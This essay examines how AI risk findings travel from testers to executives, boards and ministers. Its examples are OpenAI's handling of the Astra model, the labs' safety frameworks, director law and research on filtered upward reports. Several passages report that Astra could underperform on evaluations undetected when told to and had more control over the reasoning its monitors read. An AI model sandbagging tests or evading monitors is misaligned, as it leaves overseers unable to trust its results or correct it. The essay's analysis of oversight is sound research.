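# How executives, boards and ministers learn about AI risk from technical staff

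## Who decides about AI risk, and who tells them what they know?

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. Some of these models can now do things that could cause serious harm, such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Chief executives, company directors and government ministers decide whether to keep training such a model, how to guard it, who may use it, and what the law should require. They almost never test the models themselves. They hear about the risk from staff and advisers, many of whom learned about it secondhand.

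Economists call it *information asymmetry* when one party to a decision knows relevant things that the other does not. Every large organisation has it, and it is not a fault in itself, since people hire specialists because specialists know more. It does damage when a decision depends on something that the specialist knew and the decision-maker never learned.

Most of what leaders learn about dangerous models starts with a *capability evaluation*, a test of what a model can do, often whether it could help cause serious harm. For example, testers might give the model a program with a flaw, along with tools and time, and check whether it produces a working attack. A fixed set of such tasks with an overall score is called a benchmark.

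A *frontier safety framework* sets out what should follow from the result. It is a developer's published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has published an example, the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), with tiers of risk, measures for each tier and a way of deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies write these rules for themselves. Some law now backs them, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists partly to meet requirements in California and the European Union, but a company can still change much of what it wrote. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its models outpaced its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

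### One finding on its way up

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This is the kind of finding these frameworks exist for. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and the opinions of experts. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks (zero-day exploits) without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI has since published a fair amount about what its testers saw and how it responded, but much less about who told whom, so outsiders have to infer the middle of the reporting chain from the company's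 rules.

Researchers tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes attacks for publicly known flaws, and it scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026). Because descriptions of those flaws might have been in the model's training data (a problem called contamination), the researchers built a new set from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer after the browser opened a single file.

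A person at this level can see nearly everything, including the transcripts, the failed attempts, the weak spots in the set-up and how hard anyone really tried. Their decisions look minor, such as how many attempts to give the model or whether to mention an odd result, but nobody higher up can ask about a result they have never heard of.

**The team lead.** The lead sees scores, a comparison with the last model, and any doubts the researcher voiced. The lead can order a cleaner test, call in experts or take the matter to senior managers. At OpenAI it has become harder to say who this person is. In July 2026 the company split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and gave biological and cyber risk separate owners inside other teams. As The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* pointed out, no single team now sees all of these risks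 together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change as "deeper integration" of safety with research and model development, the technology outlet CTech reported. The change may let a cyber specialist who sits beside the people training the model hear of a result sooner, but it may also leave a finding that spans two subjects without an owner.

OpenAI's safety committee is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group approves the company's accounts of how a capability could lead to disaster, and recommends safeguards. Its members presumably read reports on the tests and seldom see the raw transcripts. They have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and test scores can't settle this because the tests measure stand-ins for real danger. A model can reach the set mark on a test without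 having crossed the threshold. A low score is also weak evidence, because better tools and prompting may later bring out more capability, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The group therefore has to make what the company calls a "holistic judgment". When the evidence is inconclusive, OpenAI has sometimes acted as though the model had crossed the threshold, as it did with Astra in August.

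**The chief executive.** OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations and gives its reasons, but the company's leadership, headed by Sam Altman, can approve or reject them. Leadership therefore makes the biggest decisions, on whether to continue development, pause it or release a model. The written rule left room for judgement. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August the company paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls, but let other work continue. It also held back some larger training runs, and restarted one of them on August 28. Someone had to decide that this satisfied the rule, but OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, as The Next Web noted.

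A company's board of directors oversees its managers and can replace the chief executive, but it does not run the business. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the leadership's decisions on safeguards. In September 2024 the company named Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, as the committee's chair and said that Altman no longer sat on it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

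Directors mostly see the information that managers give them. The law allows them to rely on it unless there are red flags, according to *Bridging the Board–Management Gap with AI* (Cutter, 2025), an article by three Stanford scholars and a company director. Directors can also ask questions, request more material or hire an outside adviser. Even so, the article cites a long series of corporate failures in which boards were badly uninformed. One difficulty is that directors who get most of their information from management will usually learn of red flags from management too.

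Outside organisations that test models or investigate incidents, known as *third-party evaluators*, can help leaders learn about AI risk. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have both commissioned METR to test models, although METR regards itself as a research organisation and does not call itself an auditor (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). OpenAI said in August that it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra. OpenAI says it "may" seek outside evaluation to help its own risk assessment and to inform the Safety Advisory Group. An evaluator's findings can therefore reach people below the board, who still have to pass them on.

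A White House official told Axios that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration that the company planned to delay the release. The administration was still working out how to review models before release, and companies did not yet know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models.

Britain's state-backed AI Security Institute tests what advanced models can do. The UK's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), reported its findings to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* on September 7, four days after Astra's release, but did not name Astra. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well above that trend. Narayan's one sentence about the trend summarized a great many test runs, and the institute had published the results in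 May.

The minister could make some decisions about funding and security guidance. Narayan cited £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one on responding to incidents with AI agents, and said the government would consider whether to strengthen its security guidance or a forthcoming statutory code. Narayan did not mention stopping a company's training run as an option.

### Two ways of not knowing

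A decision-maker along this chain can lack knowledge either because nobody has shown them the evidence (an *access gap*) or because they have the evidence but cannot judge what it means (a *comprehension gap*).

Kolter, whose own research is in machine learning, could face an access gap without a gap in understanding. If the ExploitBench result had reached the board committee as "100%" without the testers' worry about contamination, Kolter would have lacked that information, but would have needed no help to see why a perfect score on old flaws proves less than it seems to.

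Ministers can have full access to a technical report and still be unable to interpret it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on September 3, and any minister could read it. The card reports that Astra respects safety restrictions better than its predecessor did. It also reports that Astra has become harder to monitor. Astra has more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and when testers told it to do badly on evaluations on purpose, it could do so undetected. A specialist would have a view on how far the finding about monitoring should lower confidence in the finding about restrictions, but a minister without technical staff could not work this out from the text. On September 9 OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, but this does not tell a lay reader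 how much to discount the finding about restrictions.

Access gaps and comprehension gaps also need different remedies. Documents close an access gap but do little for a comprehension gap, and too many can make it worse. To close a comprehension gap, a decision-maker needs people who can understand the documents and have no reason to slant their explanations.

The people who run AI companies often understand the science themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict the structure of proteins. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI before leaving to found the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI has more of a business background, in start-ups and investing, but he works alongside a chief scientist.

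Leaders like Hassabis and Amodei could follow a test transcript, but they often lack the access and time to read one. An AI agent that works for hours leaves a very long record, and the company has many such records, so a chief executive with a company to run reads the summary. Training in one science also does not cover every subject. A physicist may be no better able than a lawyer to judge whether a particular browser attack is remarkable.

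Ministers and most outside directors usually face both gaps. They see only selected evidence, and would struggle to weigh all of it if they had it. How well they understand it depends on the subject. A director who once ran a military cyber command would grasp the browser attack immediately but might never have heard of contamination. The technical staff don't have all the answers either, since experts disagree about much of what the tests mean.

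### Why older industries have it easier

Banks, airlines and drug companies also have hierarchies, busy executives and directors who are not specialists. They have had longer to build tools that let a non-specialist rely on a specialist's work. In Schuett's example, an accounting firm audits a company by checking its accounts against a recognised standard, so a director who could not do the audit can still understand what passing it means.

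*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) found that AI evaluators had only a limited set of techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The field has progressed since then, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI was still building a replacement benchmark in-house and grading its own model on it. That was a sensible response to contamination, but it left directors and ministers with no outside measure to check the new result against.

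An AI model can also make its own test results misleading. Volkswagen's engineers had to write special software to make diesel cars behave differently during an emissions test, but Astra could underperform undetected when testers simply told it to. OpenAI saw this in trials designed to provoke the behaviour, which don't show that the model would do it unprompted. Still, a leader who sees a reassuring score now has reason to ask whether the model underperformed deliberately.

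Developers may also not know what to test for. Schuett argues that dangerous capabilities can arise unintentionally and unpredictably as companies train larger models, while acknowledging that some researchers doubt that such "emergence" is a fundamental property of larger models. Even if the doubters are right, steady growth at the current pace is enough to make a board's information out of date before its next meeting. If the length of task a model can manage doubles every five months, it grows by about half between quarterly board meetings (2^(3/5) ≈ 1.5) and more than fivefold in a year (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3). In the Astra episode, OpenAI released the model four weeks after the night it reached its conclusion, so a board that met quarterly and heard nothing in between could have missed all of it.

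Secrecy is another obstacle. What developers know about their products remains largely proprietary, and commercial considerations make it hard for them to share their risk assessments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some of this secrecy is clearly justified. Astra's testers found two previously unknown flaws in software that other people depend on, and publishing the details before the maintainers had fixed them would have helped attackers. But a ministry can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a detail for security or because it is embarrassing.

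This leaves policymakers in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma," where they may have to decide before they have clear evidence about what a model can do. If they act early, they may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, a sudden jump in capability may leave them no time to prepare. Secrecy and gaps in the science both contribute to the dilemma, but they call for different responses. A minister can demand evidence that a company already has, but producing evidence that nobody has yet will take research and time.

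## How is risk information supposed to reach the top of an AI company?

The large AI developers have published rules that cover, at least in part, how news of a dangerous model should reach the company's leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic describe most of the process, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta leave much more of it out of their public documents.

### OpenAI

According to OpenAI's April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, staff write two reports on a model that may be dangerous. The Capabilities Report gives the test results, and the Safeguards Report describes the planned protections. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both before it advises leadership.

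*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) highlights a clause that also allows leadership to decide without the group's participation. The advisers can therefore challenge management only when management includes them in the decision.

Outsiders can't easily tell who writes the reports now. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

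The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has strong formal powers. It can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. In September 2024 OpenAI said that leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. The Preparedness Framework adds no timetable. It promises the committee "visibility into processes" and whatever information its oversight requires, but directors can't ask about an event unless they know it has happened.

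Under its newer governance framework, from May 2026, OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. These records could help a director know what to watch for. OpenAI promises to show the board committee any material change to the framework, but does not promise to show it these justifications.

All of this may change. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

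### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its subject experts draft the report, and colleagues comment on the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next.

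After approving the report, they must "promptly" send it to the board, along with their decision and the internal comments. The same package goes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors. Including the comments is a good idea because a finished report tends to leave out the arguments that went into it. The comments let directors see what objections colleagues raised and whether anyone answered them.

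The board normally hears about a decision after it is made, which makes the information less helpful. Stelling and colleagues recorded that, under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the Trust received the decision, the evidence and any external feedback before the company went ahead with a deployment. The current policy has no such condition for Risk Reports, and its list of what the board and Trust receive omits external feedback.

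Risk Reports also do not accompany each new model. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model used only internally, it must do so within 30 days of concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks. But the policy's steps for approving Risk Reports and notifying the board do not extend to these analyses. A model that went from a worrying test result to release in four weeks, as Astra did, could do so between two Risk Reports.

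In one case, Anthropic's board must approve the report itself, and the Trust must also agree. This applies when the decision to go ahead relies in major part on the argument that the company's model adds little risk because competitors' models are already dangerous. An extra check is sensible here because any company in a race could make the same argument. But the chief executive and the officer handle the report first, so they presumably judge whether the argument's role was "major".

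The trustees have gained some ways to learn about risk without relying on management. According to Anthropic (2026), since April 2026 they have been entitled to regular briefings and can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the choice of reviewers. Otherwise, outside review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls this a very high bar. Anthropic also promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees. Many of them will know some of the facts firsthand, so a misleading summary would be harder to get away with.

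### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in governing these risks. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Staff presumably know which body this is, but outsiders can no longer check whether it met.

Microsoft gives designated senior executives authority over the risks. It places the framework under its ordinary corporate governance, including *internal audit*, a unit that checks the company's risk management and reports to the board. Meta refers to a leadership team and consults outside experts "where relevant".

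The table's entries for these three companies describe the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, and the companies may have revised them since.

| Company and version | Who writes the report or owns the risk | Who may challenge it | Who approves a release | What the board receives, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | Staff write a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Safety Advisory Group, but leadership can act without it | Company leadership | Committee has "visibility" and can demand reports; no timetable in the framework |
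| Anthropic (3.4, July 2026) | Subject experts | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also board and Trust | Report, decision and internal comments, promptly after approval |
| Google DeepMind (3.0, September 2025) | No named owner | Nobody named | "Appropriate governance function" | No board committee described |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Nobody named | Designated senior executives | Board oversight barely mentioned |
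| Meta | No clear owner | Outside experts, "where relevant" | A leadership team | No board committee described |

### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published scores for the frameworks of twelve developers. They have since revised the study. They used 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which includes reporting lines.

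For each criterion, the researchers looked for specific commitments in the framework and gave a score from 0% (no mention) to 100%. One researcher did the initial governance scoring, another scored the remaining groups, and two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers published their reasoning for each score, with quotations, so readers can see where they disagree with it.

Overall scores were low. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. The low scores are partly by design, because the standard comes from industries with decades more practice.

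The scores below bear most directly on what leaders hear. The medians cover all twelve companies.

| Company | Reporting risk to senior management and the board | People who can challenge management | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
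| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 25% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Median of twelve | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Microsoft scored 25% for risk reporting, which on the study's scale means that its framework partly addresses the point and gives few details. Microsoft also got the highest score of the twelve for internal audit, and 90% for describing its governance to outsiders. It is a large listed company and almost certainly has ways of reporting risk to its directors that the framework leaves out. The 25% is therefore only weak evidence about what its directors know, though it is good evidence that Microsoft has made few public promises about reporting AI risk upwards.

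OpenAI scores 90% for its board committee and 0% for internal audit. The committee can demand a report from management, but under the framework it has no auditors of its own to check whether the report is right.

No company scored above 50% for having people who can challenge management, and seven scored 10% or less. OpenAI scored 50% for its Safety Advisory Group, which also earned it 90% on a separate criterion for having an advisory committee. A stricter grader might have given OpenAI a lower score on the first criterion because leadership can bypass the group.

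The Anthropic scores are also out of date, because the researchers assessed the company's May 2025 policy. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall in the study.

The companies could improve most easily on governance, since they already know how to set up a board committee. A company that copied the best governance commitment from each of its peers would score 75%, against a median of 20%. The gap is smaller for risk analysis, where the best commitments combined would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to analyse risk well.

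### What the law expects of directors

In Delaware, where many large American companies are legally based, directors can rely on what managers tell them as long as they try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that brings important information to them. A Delaware judge described this duty in 1996 when reviewing a settlement over illegal payments to doctors by Caremark, a health-care company. Under this *Caremark duty*, directors can be liable if they never set up such a system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it.

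*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what it can look like when a board has no system for learning about risks. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak from its products killed three people, and the company recalled everything it sold. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that managers had received years of warnings about contamination but that the board's minutes showed no sign that anyone had passed them on. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

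Blue Bell replied that it had followed food-safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. The Supreme Court reasoned that managers' own safety work did not count as a system for informing the board, and that food safety was among the most central risks for a company that sold only ice cream. It was deciding whether the case could proceed, so it took the shareholder's account as true. The parties later settled.

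An AI company could similarly have excellent testers, a busy safety team and a published framework, but no rule requiring anyone to tell the directors what the tests found.

Still, the Caremark duty is easy to meet. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so a board that honestly tried to set up a reporting system will usually avoid liability, even if the system was poor. OpenAI's committee would probably be enough to defeat a claim that the board had set up no reporting system. Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so outsiders harmed by a model cannot sue under it. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, where courts can be persuaded by Delaware rulings but do not have to follow them.

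Delaware judges have also been more willing to blame directors for missing illegal conduct than for misjudging business risk. In 2009 a judge dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, partly for this reason. Judges might treat a case about a dangerous but lawful AI model more like the Citigroup case than the one over Blue Bell's ice cream. New AI laws could change this by making some failures of risk management illegal.

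### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff carry it out.

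The law lets the company choose those practices and does not require a board committee, a risk officer, or a report to directors before a release. Its only firm rule about informing directors is that they must hear about anonymous whistleblowing disclosures from staff at least once a quarter. Developers must also send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state office therefore has a clearer legal right to regular risk summaries than the company's own board does.

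A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law may give companies a reason to write vague promises, because those are harder to break.

Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must decide who is responsible for checking whether their risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025.

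The code also separates the jobs of owning each risk, monitoring how the company handles it, and overseeing the people who do both. It treats an arrangement as sufficient if a board committee or independent body does the overseeing and the executive who monitors the risks does not also run research or product development. That executive can then report a problem without delaying their own launch.

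It is hard to tell from the companies' documents how well they meet this standard. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions and also oversees whether the company follows its policy, which appears to combine two of these jobs. OpenAI gives oversight under the EU code to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary whose directors are presumably even further from the testers than the main board. The rest of OpenAI's section on responsibility is less than a page long and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details.

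### Whether the channels work

Companies do not always follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share its evaluation results. Other companies may do more in private than they promise in public. The study's scores are based only on the documents, so they do not distinguish between these cases.

AI developers hire outside evaluators to test their models and have their security certified, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outsiders check company-wide governance or compliance with a company's safety framework. Anthropic does commission a review of its compliance about once a year, but it says the review covers procedure, not substance. A reviewer could therefore confirm that the board got its report on time without checking whether the report was accurate.

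There is one small glimpse of a report's contents. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It said that its internal Capability Report, which is meant for its leaders, had disclosed the missing techniques. This doesn't show whether the leaders noticed the disclosure.

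A proper test would trace particular findings from the testers to the directors, comparing what the testers knew with what the directors heard and when. The frameworks contain no records that would allow this comparison, and they give no figures for how often OpenAI's leadership has overruled its advisers or how often any board has sent a risk report back with questions.

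## Why does bad news weaken on its way up a hierarchy?

*Upward filtering* is the loss, delay or softening of information as it passes from lower to higher levels of an organisation. Researchers have looked for it in laboratories, factories, hospitals, a phone company and NASA. The evidence comes from organisations other than AI companies, and much of it is older than the AI industry.

Some filtering is necessary. In *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, Barndt (1981) notes that organisations expect staff to leave out what a manager doesn't need. But staff also leave out things the manager does need, and Barndt cites two laboratory studies that measured how much. In both, participants played employees of a fictional organisation and decided which facts to pass to a superior. Independent judges had marked the important facts beforehand. Charles O'Reilly and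 Karlene Roberts found in 1974 that participants passed on 72% of the important facts. David Boyles and Harvey Wicker found 63% in one experiment and 77% in another.

O'Reilly and Roberts's subjects passed on 73% of the facts they had, and an important fact was no more likely to get through than a trivial one. In an unpublished master's thesis by Boyles and Wicker, subjects were somewhat better at telling the two apart. Nobody in these experiments had a career or a real project at stake, so the figures in real organizations could be better or worse. They are still a rough guide to how much one person leaves out.

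### Four handovers

Small losses compound when a message passes through several people. At OpenAI, a finding goes from a researcher to a team lead, then to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board's safety committee. Four layers have to pass it on before a director hears it. If each layer passes on a serious warning with probability 0.8, a little better than the laboratory figures, the warning reaches the board with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

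The board also has to interpret silence. Suppose a director initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious problem. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the problem, and the board would hear about 82 of them. It would hear nothing about the other 118 or about the 800 sound models, assuming that nobody raises false alarms. Hearing nothing should therefore lower the director's estimate only from 20% to about 13%, because 118 of the 918 models the board hears nothing about would have a serious problem. If the researcher reported straight to the board, with the same 0.8 chance of speaking up, silence would lower the estimate to about 5%.

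At the laboratory rates Barndt collected, the warning would reach the director 16% to 35% of the time. If the director heard nothing, the chance of a problem would be 14% to 17%.

Cutting two of the layers would raise a board's chance of hearing the warning from 41% to 64%. Adding a second route of four layers would raise it to 65%, but only if the two routes fail independently. They wouldn't if the same manager sat on both, or if staff on both had the same reason to keep quiet.

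The 0.8 is invented, and it probably wouldn't stay fixed as a company added layers. *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) found that middle managers passed fewer suggestions upwards in a more hierarchical firm, although information economists had expected them to pass more. The study was about useful ideas, and people may treat warnings differently. But if the result also holds for warnings, each extra layer adds a handover and makes the people at the other handovers more reluctant to pass them on.

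The calculation also leaves out warnings that arrive in a softened form. These may be worse than silence, because the director then believes they have heard the warning.

### Reluctance to be the messenger

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people avoid passing on bad news that has nothing to do with them. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the set-up. While each of 36 subjects worked on a dummy task, an experimenter announced that another participant, who was out of the room, should call home. The experimenter told some subjects that the news was good and others that it was bad. The missing participant, who was actually the researchers' assistant, then walked in. All but one of the subjects mentioned the message. Of those who had heard that the news was good, 82% also said so, compared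 with only 26% of those who had heard that it was bad, even after the assistant asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". With 36 people split between two conditions, the percentages are rough, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance. The subjects faced no punishment and the recipient was a stranger of equal rank, so the reluctance seems to exist even without office politics. The experiment can't show how strong the reluctance is when the recipient is a boss who has a right to the news.

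Tesser, Rosen and a colleague ran a follow-up in 1972, in which some subjects met the person the news was for and others met a bystander. Of those who met a bystander, 85% said what kind of news it was. Of those who met the person concerned, all said so when the news was good, but only half did when it was bad. Testers in a company might similarly discuss a problem among themselves for some time before anyone tells the executive whose launch it threatens.

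People behave this way outside the laboratory too. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Passengers returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, except in Madrid. The difference appeared only when the message was important. The passengers didn't know they were in an experiment and would never meet the recipient, so neither embarrassment nor a wish to please the researchers explains the result.

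Head and colleagues expected a similar result among managers but did not find it. They had 35 students play middle managers who relayed budget decisions to the supervisors below them, and predicted that the students would send refusals by memo to avoid delivering them in person. The students mostly chose to deliver refusals in person. One difference from the earlier experiments was that the students' instructions made passing on the news part of the job. This result is mildly encouraging for frameworks like Anthropic's, which oblige named people to send a report to the board. But the students were giving bad news to people with less power than themselves, which is much safer than giving it to a chief executive.

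### Ambition and distrust

Staff have more reason to keep quiet when the person they report to controls their career. For *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read studied 52 pairs of managers and their direct superiors at three American companies. He asked the subordinates which work problems gave them the most difficulty, and asked the superiors which problems they thought those were. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two agreed, with a correlation of about −0.4. The link was stronger when the subordinate distrusted the superior.

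Read's method has the advantage that nobody had to admit to misleading a boss. However, two people can disagree about which problem is worst even if neither has hidden anything, and an ambitious manager may talk to the boss about other things.

Athanassiades argued in 1973 that subordinates distort reports to serve their own ends, and found more distortion among ambitious or insecure people. People with more freedom in how they did their work distorted their reports less.

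Later studies disagree about whether ambition is linked to distorted messages. According to Barndt, O'Reilly's laboratory and field work in 1978 found only weak statistical support for a link, and O'Reilly concluded that ambition mattered little. Hubbell (2000), in *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?*, reports that a 1980 study by Gaines found the opposite of what Read and Athanassiades had found. Hubbell's own earlier experiment partly agreed with Gaines, since people in the ambitious condition tended to choose more truthful messages. Hubbell attributes the conflict to a difference in method, since Gaines separated several kinds of distorted message and the earlier researchers treated distortion as one thing.

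Ambition could plausibly lead employees to report bad news as well as to withhold it. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, suggested in the 1950s that subordinates pass on bad news if the boss would find out anyway, or would be embarrassed in front of more senior people by not knowing it. An ambitious employee then gains by being the first to tell the boss. If Simon was right, an outside evaluator could improve a company's internal reporting without finding anything new, because staff who expect the boss to hear from the evaluator have a reason to report the problem first.

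The evidence on trust is more consistent. Barndt reviewed four studies of trust, and all of them linked trust in a superior with more open or accurate reports. But O'Reilly found that even subordinates who trusted their boss tended to hold back important information when it was unfavourable.

Leaders can influence how much bad news weakens by what they tell their staff. According to Hubbell, Fulk and Mani found in 1986 that subordinates withheld and distorted more information when their superiors withheld information from them. A chief executive who doesn't tell the safety team about launch plans may therefore get worse safety reports.

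More recent surveys give mixed results. Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021), in *Can we talk?*, surveyed staff at a large health-care organisation over three weeks. They counted both silence and vague answers that hid the "dirty details" as withholding. Staff who felt empowered, which went with a good relationship with their boss, withheld less. The difference was larger where people were less focused on the bottom line. *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations*, a survey of senior civilian employees of the US Army, found no conclusive link between the quality of employees' relationships with their bosses and their inclination to distort bad news. Both studies rely on questionnaires, and people who mislead their managers may not be frank with researchers either.

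### Conclusions without the doubts

Information can weaken even when everyone is honest and nobody is afraid. James March and Herbert Simon explained how in *Organizations* (1958). A person examines some evidence, draws a conclusion, and passes on only the conclusion. The next person treats it as a fact and builds on it. March and Simon called this *uncertainty absorption*, because the uncertainty stays with whoever summarised the evidence. The people above can't check the conclusion, so they have to judge it by how much they trust its source.

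Leaving probabilities out of reports matters most when a leader has to combine several reports. Suppose four teams each test a different safeguard on a model, and each thinks there is a 10% chance that its safeguard has a serious hole. Each team reasonably reports that its safeguard probably works. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious hole is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. An executive who reads the four reports can't calculate this without the 10% figures, and may easily conclude that all the safeguards probably work and that there is little to worry about.

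March and Simon proposed this as a theory of how organisations work, and gave no measurements of how much gets lost. A simple example would be passing on Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench without mentioning the worry about contamination.

Encouraging people to speak up does little to stop doubts dropping out of a summary, since the summariser isn't hiding anything. Sending some of the doubts along with the conclusion helps more. Anthropic does this when it attaches colleagues' comments to its Risk Reports. A separate problem is that an adviser whose interests differ from the leader's may slant a conclusion on purpose.

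### Silence as a habit

Management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that keeping quiet can become a shared habit. In their account, the habit starts with managers who dislike criticism and assume that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and give staff few ways to comment. Staff compare experiences and come to believe that speaking up is useless or dangerous. New arrivals pick up the belief from colleagues and may never test it.

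This was a theory, and Milliken and Morrison's first attempt to gather evidence was small. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), they and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, mostly in business services and similar fields. 85% of them remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. A single occasion was enough to count, so the reasons are more informative than the total. The most common reason, given by 30%, was fear of getting a bad label, such as troublemaker. A quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference, and 22.5% feared retaliation. Laws against retaliation would help with that last fear, but they can't stop colleagues from thinking someone is a nuisance, or make a manager listen.

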